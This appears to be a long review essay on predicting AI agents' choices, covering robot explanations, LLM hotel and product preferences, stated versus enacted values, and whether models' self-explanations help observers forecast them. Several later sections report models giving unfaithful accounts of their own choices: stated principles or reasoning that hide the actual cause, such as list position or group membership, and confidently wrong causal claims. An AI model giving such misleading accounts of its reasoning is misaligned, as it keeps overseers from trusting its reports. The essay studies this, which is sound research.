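The appendix is more likely to be right. Participants made a prediction without an explanation before every prediction with one, so the comparison with no explanation had the most data and should have the smallest standard error. The ratio of 14.15 has the smallest standard error. The difference matters because an odds ratio of 14.15 would raise a 50% chance of predicting correctly to about 93%, while one of 4.01 would raise it to 80%.

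People's predictions were not significantly more or less accurate with the new method than with the expert's explanations, though the sample was too small to establish that the two were equally good. The explanations also often named the agent's destination. Someone told that the engineer is heading for rubble in a certain room can work out the next step without knowing what the engineer would do elsewhere. To find out whether people had learned the agent's strategy, the researchers would have had to ask them to predict its choices in new situations without explanations.

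### When the explanation is wrong

Language models sometimes invent facts, so Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark anything in the explanations that seemed false or illogical. Real errors had no significant effect on how well people predicted the agent's choices. Errors that participants perceived were associated with worse predictions only in the comparison between the new method and the expert.

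The researchers also found no significant relationship between the errors people marked and the real ones, and concluded that people can't reliably detect errors. The data are weaker than this suggests. Explanations with real errors had 1.62 times the odds of being marked, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.26 to 10, so people could have been fairly good at detecting errors or no good at all. The interviews are more worrying, because some participants noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it at least as much as a better one, since it could have been true of some other agent.

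An error's effect on prediction probably depends on what the error is about. If an explanation of the delivery past three people gets the corridor's name wrong, the operator's forecasts won't suffer. A false claim about when the robot would have chosen differently is particularly harmful because it is so specific. Suppose the detour took three minutes and the explanation reads, "I would have taken the short route with one person fewer." The operator will infer that *w* is between 1 and 1.5, and will expect the robot to refuse a two-minute detour around one person. If *w* is actually 3.5, the robot will make that detour.

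These explanations can be wrong even without a language model, since most of them come from an approximate copy of the agent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' influence predictors, added together, picked the agent's action about 72% of the time on the grid. The decision trees in *Distal Explanations* matched between 68% and 97% of the agents' actions, depending on the environment. A team using the delivery robot could check each counterfactual before showing it to the operator by running the robot's own policy on the changed situation.

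### When contrast doesn't help

Contrastive explanations are usually shorter than full ones because they leave out whatever the action and the alternative have in common. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies this in belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In one example, an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it took its own card has six parts, including that it had the card, that it preferred using its own card to borrowing one, and that it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, the explanation includes only the first two of these.

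The short answer is better for the person who asked, but it leaves out the preference for kitchen coffee. An operator who later has to predict whether the agent will go to the shop would learn more from the long answer.

Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations in a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Excluding careless and inconsistent responses left 104 people for the analysis. Some had seen full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds for six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, and had no significant preference in the other two.

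The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did, with median ratings of 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither group differed significantly in trust from the people who saw no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Participants also rated how well they felt they understood the systems, and the contrastive group's ratings were significantly higher in only one scenario. Nobody had to predict anything, so these results don't show which explanations would have led to better predictions.

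Two other comparisons leave the same gap. Winikoff describes a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, although they helped people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) measured only whether 17 people preferred counterfactual or causal explanations of devices in a smart home. The two kinds differed only in wording when the user could not have changed the outcome.

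A contrastive explanation can also answer the wrong question. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation contrasted this with tossing it in the air. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to turn, because that was true in both cases. It therefore wouldn't have helped someone wondering why the robot hadn't waited longer. Winikoff suspects that this is why people preferred the full explanation in that scenario, and recommends letting users specify the alternative themselves.

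If an operator predicts that a delivery robot will take the short route and it takes the long one, the prediction automatically supplies the foil, the alternative that the explanation must address. The explanation can then describe the most similar situation in which the robot would have taken the short route. Afterwards, the operator should predict a new case, to test whether the explanation taught them anything beyond that one delivery. Boggess and colleagues used a similar test for their "why not" explanations of robot teams. Participants saw a failed task and its explanation on one map, then predicted the robots' behaviour on another.

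## Forecasting a language model from its past answers and settings

Someone who uses a language model to book hotels or write software forecasts its choices from its past answers, the instructions they gave it and its reputation, because they have no reward function to consult and usually no reward bars to read. Past answers help only if the priorities behind them carry over to the next request, and a language model may not have priorities stable enough for this.

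### What a model will pay for

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, looked for stable priorities by having models choose between hotel rooms. They told each model that the user relied on it for every decision, then gave it 240 pairs of rooms. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel's club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night).

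The researchers then fitted a formula in which each feature has a fixed weight and the model is more likely to choose the room with the higher total. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on each dollar of price gives the model's willingness to pay, the most it would add to the bill for that feature. This is the same kind of ratio as the delivery robot's *w*, with money in place of minutes. The table shows willingness to pay for three features, alongside Masiero and colleagues' 2015 estimates for human guests.

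| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |

The formula fitted Gemini's choices very well (0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit), GPT-4o's fairly well (0.80) and Llama's less well (0.63). Several smaller models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, so the researchers could not estimate sensible values for them. These results suggest that an operator could learn the trade-offs that at least some language models make. But an operator who assumed the model weighed features as a typical guest does would predict its choices poorly, because all three models gave less weight to the view than people did and much more to the club and the right to cancel.

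These figures support forecasts when the gap between the price and a model's figure is wide. If club access costs HK$400 more and the rooms are otherwise the same, all three models should choose the room with access. At HK$800 more, Gemini should still choose it based on its figure of HK$849, but not based on the HK$725 estimate that the researchers got when they swapped the order of the two rooms in every pair.

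The order of the rooms also affected the models' choices. Converted into money, the published coefficients imply that Llama's preference for the first room was worth roughly HK$960, more than it would pay for a harbour view. Gemini's was worth only about HK$100. An operator who ignored the order would often mispredict Llama, even if they judged the rooms themselves correctly.

The wording of the prompt also affected what the models would pay. When Reusens and colleagues removed a mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's willingness to pay for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Adding a few lines about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets almost doubled what Gemini would pay for a harbour view, and more than quadrupled the figure for the other two models. A hotel could exploit this by describing its rooms at greater length. When the researchers only rephrased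 the prompt, Gemini's values changed little, while some of Llama's turned negative. An operator can measure a model's stability by asking it the same question in several ways.

Information about the user changed Gemini's choices most, as it should for an assistant acting for someone else, but the changes were extreme. When Gemini was told that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it took the cheaper room every time. When it was told that the user's company was paying and wanted the stay to be comfortable, it would apparently have paid HK$92,562 for club access. No room cost more than HK$3,200, so this figure means that Gemini had almost stopped considering price. The direction of these changes was easy to guess, but it would have been harder to guess that Gemini would refuse to pay even slightly more for a room that the student could cancel.

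### The same choice in a different context

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. Before some of the questions, they added a cue that would make a person think of the purchase as a pleasure or as a chore. For example, the buyer had just earned a small reward and wanted a treat, or this was an ordinary purchase with no special reason behind it. The cues changed the context but not the products or, in most cases, what the user needed.

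Every model chose the premium product more often after a cue that suggested pleasure, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The cue about a treat raised the share of premium choices by 248% compared with the matching practical cue. Even paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised it by 36%.

Within a given context, the choices responded consistently to price and quality. Doubling the price of the premium product relative to the standard one cut the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised that share by 44. A model can therefore look consistent to an operator who always uses it in the same setting, but choose differently when someone else introduces the same purchase in another way.

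Earlier messages in a conversation can also have this effect. The researchers put eight other shopping problems before the final question and left out the answers so that the model had no choices to copy. As the number of pleasure cues in these problems rose from none to eight, the share of premium choices in the final question rose from 49% to 74%, although that question had no cue. An operator who tests a model with single questions but uses it in long conversations has tested it under conditions that differ from its actual use.

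Context had the largest effect on choices that were nearly even to begin with, so forecasts are most reliable where the model strongly preferred one option without any cue.

Someone who reasons by analogy with people will get only part of this right. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that people become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality when they think of a purchase as a pleasure. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. An operator could therefore correctly predict that a model will buy the better knife as a treat, but be wrong about what it will do if that knife's price rises.

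The operator also cannot assume that a more capable model will be less sensitive to the cues. The largest of three Gemma models was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Letting four Qwen models reason before they answered made two of them more sensitive and none of them less.

### Stated values and decisions

Earlier studies found that some models rank their values differently when asked about them than when making choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for ten models and 47 Americans. They used ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, achievement and benevolence. The models and the people first filled in a questionnaire that asked how much they resembled the people described in short portraits. They then chose among four actions, each serving a different value, in situations taken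 from 3,000 Reddit posts.

Across the ten values, the correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Squaring these correlations suggests that stated values account for about 10% of the variation in the models' choices and 17% in the people's, so a model's description of its values is a poor basis for a forecast. With only ten values to compare, the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

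The choices also varied less than the questionnaire scores when the researchers reworded the prompts in five ways, by an average of 2.5% compared with 9.3%. Wording mattered a great deal in the hotel experiment. The results may differ because the researchers here reworded the instructions but not the options, and they averaged over thousands of decisions, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

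The ten models, five American and five Chinese, used the ten values almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is noise, because each person answered about 110 questions and most models answered 75,000, but people surely differ more than these models do. An operator who knows how often one of these models favours security over achievement therefore has a good idea of how often the others do. This is less help in predicting individual cases, which is what operators have to do, because two models can each favour security in 12% of cases without favouring it in the same ones.

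Telling a model which value to follow makes it more predictable, though not completely. Four of the models picked the action that best matched a given value 88.7% of the time. When asked instead to answer as a person who strongly held that value, they were less accurate, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent whose instructions say "you care above all about security" will usually choose as the operator intended, but the operator should still check the cases that matter.

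### Ability and priorities are different forecasts

An assistant needs ability to read a hotel's cancellation terms correctly, but how much more it will pay for a room that the user can cancel depends on its priorities. An assistant that never makes a mistake could still be willing to pay a lot more for that room or very little more.

Predicting a model's ability takes different evidence from predicting its choices. An operator can check a model's past work against the right answers and expect a model that solved a hard problem to solve similar, easier ones. A choice between rooms, like each of the robot's deliveries, only narrows down the possible trade-offs behind it, because there is no right answer to check it against.

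Operators can also mistake a misreading for a priority, or the reverse. Suppose the assistant books a room that the user can't cancel. It may have misread the terms, or it may have read them correctly and decided that a cancellable room cost too much. If price was the reason, it will switch once the cancellable room is cheap enough, but if it misread the terms, it may repeat the mistake at any price. Asking it to list the terms of both rooms would help show which happened.

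Research on how people extrapolate from a language model's answers has measured in detail what they believe about its abilities. These results are useful because they show people's habits of extrapolation, but they don't measure how well people predict a model's priorities.

### What one answer leads people to expect

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people who have seen a model answer one question judge how it would answer another, which the paper calls the human generalization function. In each trial, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised or kept the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

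For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They learn nothing about a model's arithmetic, for example, from seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find the pairs that would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT ranked the first higher about 81% of the time, so people's generalisations follow a pattern.

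Mistakes affected people's estimates more than successes did. BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. If a model fails a basic question about colours, people expect it to do worse on chemistry, but a right answer barely raises their expectations. This is sensible when judging people, because someone who can't do easy problems rarely manages hard ones, but language models don't follow this pattern. Llama 2 70B, for instance, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed a short arithmetic problem, although seeing the first answer had made people more confident about the second.

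Generalising in this way can make a stronger model less reliable in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who tries both will probably give A only arithmetic, which it will get right, but will trust B with all three subjects. If the three come up equally often, B will get a third of its answers wrong.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight of them with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model.

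The second result is weaker than it sounds. Under the strictest standard, scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model, and they came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. These scores depend almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions the model got wrong. That confidence averaged a little over 60% for both models, so people were about equally misled about each model's mistakes, though GPT-4 made fewer of them.

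The models in this study are now outdated, and its scores can't be applied to current ones. The habit it measured may have lasted longer, because failures did the most to lower users' expectations, and users see fewer failures as models improve.

### Expecting one all-round intelligence

People also have expectations about AI in general, before they have seen any answers. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured these with item response theory, which test designers use to separate how able a student is from how hard an exam is. In its simplest form,

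score = f(*a* − *d*),

where *a* is the student's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the questions and f turns the difference into a number of correct answers. Kelly and colleagues applied the formula to people's guesses about someone else's score. The value of *a* is then the ability that the guesser believes the other has.

In a January 2023 study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers had picked AI systems that were about as accurate in each subject as the human partners, so any difference between the estimates for human and AI partners came from what people expected of AI.

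Among participants who never learned the real scores, those with an AI partner expected it to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, while those with a human partner expected a gap of only 0.8. Feedback after every set corrected most of this, mainly in the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, people still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate humans.

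People noticed that their partner was better at some subjects than others. The formula fitted their guesses better with a separate ability for each subject than with a single ability. But people expected an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. For example, after the first round with the weaker AI systems, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low.

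They also relied less on their own ability when making guesses about AI partners. The formula that best fitted their guesses about human partners started from the participant's own ability and adjusted it up or down, but for AI partners a formula that ignored it did slightly better. People who readily assume that an agent shares their goals, as several did with the learning robots, may be more cautious about assuming that it shares their abilities.

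People could make a similar mistake about an assistant's priorities, though nobody in the study judged those. An operator who has seen an assistant guard a customer's privacy may conclude that it is careful in general and expect it to be careful with money too. The hotel and shopping experiments give no reason to expect that.

### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

Many people now write instructions for their own chatbots, usually as a system prompt, a text given to the model before the conversation begins. They have to predict how the chatbot will behave before seeing any of its answers. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested how well people do this and built a display that shows what a prompt does inside the model.

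The display covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic and honest. For each pair, the researchers did the following:

1. They had one language model write system prompts calling for each of the opposites, and 40 situations that would bring the trait out, such as a friend losing a job.
2. They ran these through the chatbot's model, Llama 3.2 3B, and kept the responses that another model judged to show the intended trait.
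3. They averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for the responses on each side. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction, **b**, that stands for the trait.
4. For a user's prompt, they took the activations **a** at the last piece of text and measured how far these point in that direction, which is **a** · **b** / ‖**b**‖. They rescaled the result so that users could compare traits.

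The user sees the results as a circular chart in which a longer wedge means a stronger trait. To check the scores, the researchers used prompts written to express a trait at one of five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits, including empathy and toxicity. It explained 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The chart is therefore less dependable for sycophancy and hallucination, two of the traits that users most need to know about.

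Eighty people wrote a system prompt for a companion that would offer emotional support and rated how strongly they expected it to show each trait. The 42 people in the display group then saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with their companion and revise its prompt.

The ratings differed significantly from the model's scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and truthful than they scored, and less sycophantic. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias, although people also expected the chatbots to be slightly less respectful and slightly more antisocial than they scored. The largest error was that people greatly underestimated how serious their chatbots would be, which had little to do with optimism.

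These errors are hard to interpret, partly because the scores describe activations and nobody compared people's ratings with what the chatbots said. The comparison also depends on putting 0-to-10 ratings and activations on a common scale, and the researchers acknowledge that their conversion may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were. Ratings and scores were positively correlated for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy) regardless of scaling, so people who wrote warmer prompts knew that they had done so, even if they misjudged by how much.

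It remains unknown whether the chart helped people predict their chatbots, because they rated the traits only before seeing it. Afterwards, the researchers asked only how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. The groups also did not differ in how often they revised their prompts or in the traits of their final chatbots. People still found the chart helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7.

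The group with the chart reported more trust in the chatbot at the end (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042). Of ten comparisons between the groups' questionnaire answers, only this one was significant. The group had also been somewhat more trusting before it saw the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. So the study gives only weak evidence that the chart raised trust. Even if it did, that would not be reassuring, because nothing suggests that people became better at knowing when to trust the chatbot.

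One participant's experience hints that such a chart might help people anticipate a chatbot's behavior. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the model was not prioritizing them, and then received false information. A forward prediction test, in which people predict the chatbot's replies to specific messages, could show whether the chart helps.

### Reading values from a day's behaviour

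Watching an agent act provides evidence that is missing from its instructions. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides for itself what to do in a simulated home. It has a numerical weight for each of seven values, including achievement, pleasure, stewardship of the home and physical security. A language model proposes goals that serve the heavily weighted values, and a conventional planning program turns the goals into actions.

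The researchers showed people 16 recordings of the agent's behaviour, each made with particular weights on seven values, and asked them to rank the values by how much they seemed to matter to the agent. They collected three rankings of each recording, 48 in all. These agreed with the true weights clearly more often than random rankings did. The paper shows this result as two overlapping distributions and gives no average in its main text, so it's hard to say how much better than chance people were.

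This was also a favourable case, because the agent's designers told it to maximise its weighted values and a second pass by the language model checked each plan against them. Most language-model agents have no explicit list of weighted values, so the people watching them would first have to work out which values to consider.

Some behaviour is uninformative here too, like the delivery robot's trips down empty corridors. Tidying a room serves both stewardship and what the researchers call environmental security, and the two tended to rise together in the agent's plans. Someone who watches it tidy all day can't tell which one it cares about. They would learn much more about how it ranks stewardship and pleasure from an hour in which it has to choose between cleaning the kitchen and playing a game.

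The agent's condition can hide its values too. An agent that valued achievement most went to bed first when it started the day exhausted. A person who saw only that morning might conclude that it valued rest most, and would then mispredict its behavior whenever it woke up rested. Zhang and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the agent's next day, so we don't know whether people who ranked its values correctly could have used the ranking to predict what it would do.

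### How much the record contains

People may predict an agent badly because the record of its behaviour contains too little information, or because they miss information that is there. One way to find out which is to see how well a computer program predicts the agent from the same record.

In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) built such a program for agents that bargain in writing. In one game, two agents divide a sum of money that shrinks with each round of delay. In another, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The program had to predict the decisions of 91 agents that were new to it, which student teams had built for a competition. It could use up to 16 complete earlier games by each agent. Going by the dataset's totals, 16 bargaining games contain nearly 50 decisions.

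The program also learned from 13 other agents that had played thousands of games. For each decision, it used the offers so far, the text of the conversation, and the internal activations of a small language model that had read both. The table shows how well it predicted whether an agent would accept an offer in the bargaining game. The score is the chance that it would give an accepted offer a higher probability of acceptance than a rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5.

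| Earlier games by the same agent | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.83 |

The record of an unfamiliar agent therefore contains a good deal of usable information. The score was still rising at 16 games, so an operator who has seen only two or three is unlikely to know the agent well. Part of the gain came from knowing which games were the agent's own, since the score after 16 games fell to 0.78 without that label.

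In haggling, by contrast, the best score was already about 0.81 with no earlier games and rose only to 0.85 with 16. When the researchers removed the facts of the game, such as the offers and the round, the score of one version of the program dropped from 0.83 to 0.62. In a situation like this, an operator may learn more from studying what the agent stands to gain or lose than from studying the agent itself.

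Simply giving the record to a large language model worked less well. Given the current game and the same 16 earlier ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.77 in bargaining, even though the student agents ran on models from the same family. It was far worse at predicting the size of an agent's next offer, where always guessing the average would have been more accurate. Operators should be cautious about relying on a chatbot to predict what another agent will do next.

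The 91 agents also show why a language model's reputation can be a poor guide to an agent's behavior. They all ran on two closely related Gemini models but differed in their prompts, fixed rules and surrounding code. A user who knew only the underlying language model could not have told them apart.

Shapira and colleagues did not test people, so their scores show how well an operator could predict an agent's decisions from the record, but not how well operators actually do. A better program might also score higher. The natural next experiment is to give people the same 16 games and ask them to predict the same decisions. They would also need to see some games by other agents to know which of an agent's habits were unusual.

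## Using a language model's own explanations to predict it

An operator can ask a language model why it made a choice. The model will nearly always produce a reason, usually one that sounds sensible. Researchers have tested whether these reasons help people predict what the model will do next.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, took the kind of counterfactual test that Hase and Bansal had used with classifiers and applied it to explanations written in ordinary language. The test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to a changed question. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't,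 its answer is correct, but its explanation has misled the observer.

Most later studies use a fuller version:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researcher changes the question.
3. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the new answer.
4. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
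5. The researcher puts the changed question to the model separately and compares its answer with both predictions.

Suppose a manager asks a company's AI assistant where an employee is. The assistant knows the employee is at a medical appointment and refuses to answer, explaining, "I keep health information private unless someone may be in danger." In a changed version of the question, a fire alarm has gone off and the manager needs to know whether anyone is still inside. An observer who has seen only the refusal will probably predict another one, but an observer who has also read the explanation will expect an answer, because the explanation puts safety above privacy. If the assistant refuses again, reading the explanation has made the second observer's prediction worse.

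One changed question proves little, so the researcher might try ten, varying the danger and how sensitive the information is. If the observer predicts six answers correctly without the explanation and eight with it, the gain is 20 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the normalised gain, which is the share of errors removed. In this example, the explanation removes two of four errors, so the normalised gain is 50%. A negative value means observers did worse with the explanation.

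Chen and colleagues left out step 3. They counted only changed questions to which the explanation implies an answer. They measured the explanation's precision, which is the share of predictions that match the model's answers to those questions, and its generality, which is how varied those questions are. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was 81% to 84% for GPT-4 and about 77% for GPT-3.5. Guessing would give 50%, but because they left out step 3, we can't tell how many answers people would have predicted correctly without the explanation.

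### Convincing explanations can mislead people

As in Hase and Bansal's study, people's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to usefulness. Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations for factual accuracy and logic, and these ratings barely correlated with precision (about 0.02). Raters agreed with each other more than that (a correlation of about 0.38), so noise in the ratings doesn't account for the result. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

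*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested how well 28 volunteers, all at least occasional users of language models, could predict GPT-4's answers to changed general-knowledge questions with and without its explanations. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

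The volunteers' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People did well when an explanation included a rule that also covered the changed question. They had more trouble when the change affected something the explanation took for granted. For example, one explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and the changed question altered the conditions. On questions that reversed a background assumption, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing.

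Some details in the explanations were also persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

### Gains on structured judgements

Studies that use language models as observers can cover far more cases. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In six, the model read a short profile and made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each profile was paired with another real one that differed in one or two features. The seventh, Moral Machines, consisted of dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit when it can't avoid everyone.

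Five language models served as observers. Explanations improved their predictions of all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points on average. Their accuracy in predicting GPT-5.2 rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. The normalised gain was lowest, at 11%, for the smallest model, but reached 37% for a model with only four billion parameters. Among the leading commercial models, larger ones did not consistently give more useful explanations.

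Explanations helped least in the dilemmas, where the average normalised gain was 6%, compared with 43% for judgements about diabetes. For one Gemma model it was −30%. This is discouraging for predicting how a model trades off values, but the datasets also differed in other ways, including how the researchers built the changed questions.

One dilemma shows how a model's explanation can hide a priority. If a vehicle continued straight, four men would die, and if it swerved, four women would die. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, though an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue. Both choices spared the women, which the stated principle doesn't explain. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly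 on the same question. The researchers took only one answer per question, so the result could partly be due to chance, but an operator would be wise to test such a principle with the groups reversed.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 8% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 15% for the smallest model. Some observers may have been wrong before reading the explanation, so these figures are best read as upper limits on how often explanations misled everyone.

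Part of the remaining error arises because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues calculated the best score an observer could get by knowing the model's most common answer to every question. That score corresponds to normalised gains of 78% and 91%, but the gain from the explanations was only about 35% for both models. Better explanations could therefore make these models much easier to predict.

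### Unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations

Explanations did much worse when tested on surprising behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of examples, mostly from real users' conversations with chatbots. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each prompt and had a language model look for unexpected behaviour in them. An agent then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

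In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. After the agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 did. The original names suggested a range that the code didn't follow.

Observers read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would make the model's behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B explained their own behaviour, and the five observers ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The observers predicted no better with these explanations than with the conversation alone.

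Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations, each listing the likely causes of a behaviour and the edits that had revealed them. After this training, the models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The models confidently named specific changes that would alter the behaviour, and were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict many of the outcomes from the conversation, so they had more correct predictions that a wrong explanation could change.

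In a simpler test, the models judged who was to blame in a personal dispute after the user had offered an opinion. Such training taught Qwen3-8B to cite the user's opinion when explaining its verdicts, but not to distinguish the cases where that explanation was true. When the researchers asked the trained model why it had reached its verdict, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of the cases where it had made little or no difference.

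A model's written reasoning can also leave out the cause of its choice. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses. An operator who believed the reasoning would have expected the model to pick the show wherever it was on the list.

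### What kind of explanation helps

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

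The researchers found the influential parts of a passage by altering it and seeing how the model's answer changed. They put the results into a sentence template, such as "The model mainly relied on [line]."

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words in it | 8.1 to 8.9 |
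| Reason given after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Making the evidence read more smoothly did not make it more useful, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding about plausible explanations.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may be specific to this task. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning included the observation that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question was when that office was founded, so the reasoning made it almost obvious that the model would decline to answer. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between step-by-step reasoning and reasons given afterwards. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found the explanations written for users more helpful than the models' full reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

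### How much is self-knowledge?

A model's explanation might help an observer predict the model because it contains information the model has about itself, or because any sensible account of the problem would help. To distinguish these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | Normalised gain with the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
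|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation improved predictions of its behavior more than another model's explanation did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage is statistically clear, but the other model's explanation still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. In the dilemmas, the advantage was only 0.9 points.

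Hong and Roth similarly found that Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that any of the models could have provided.

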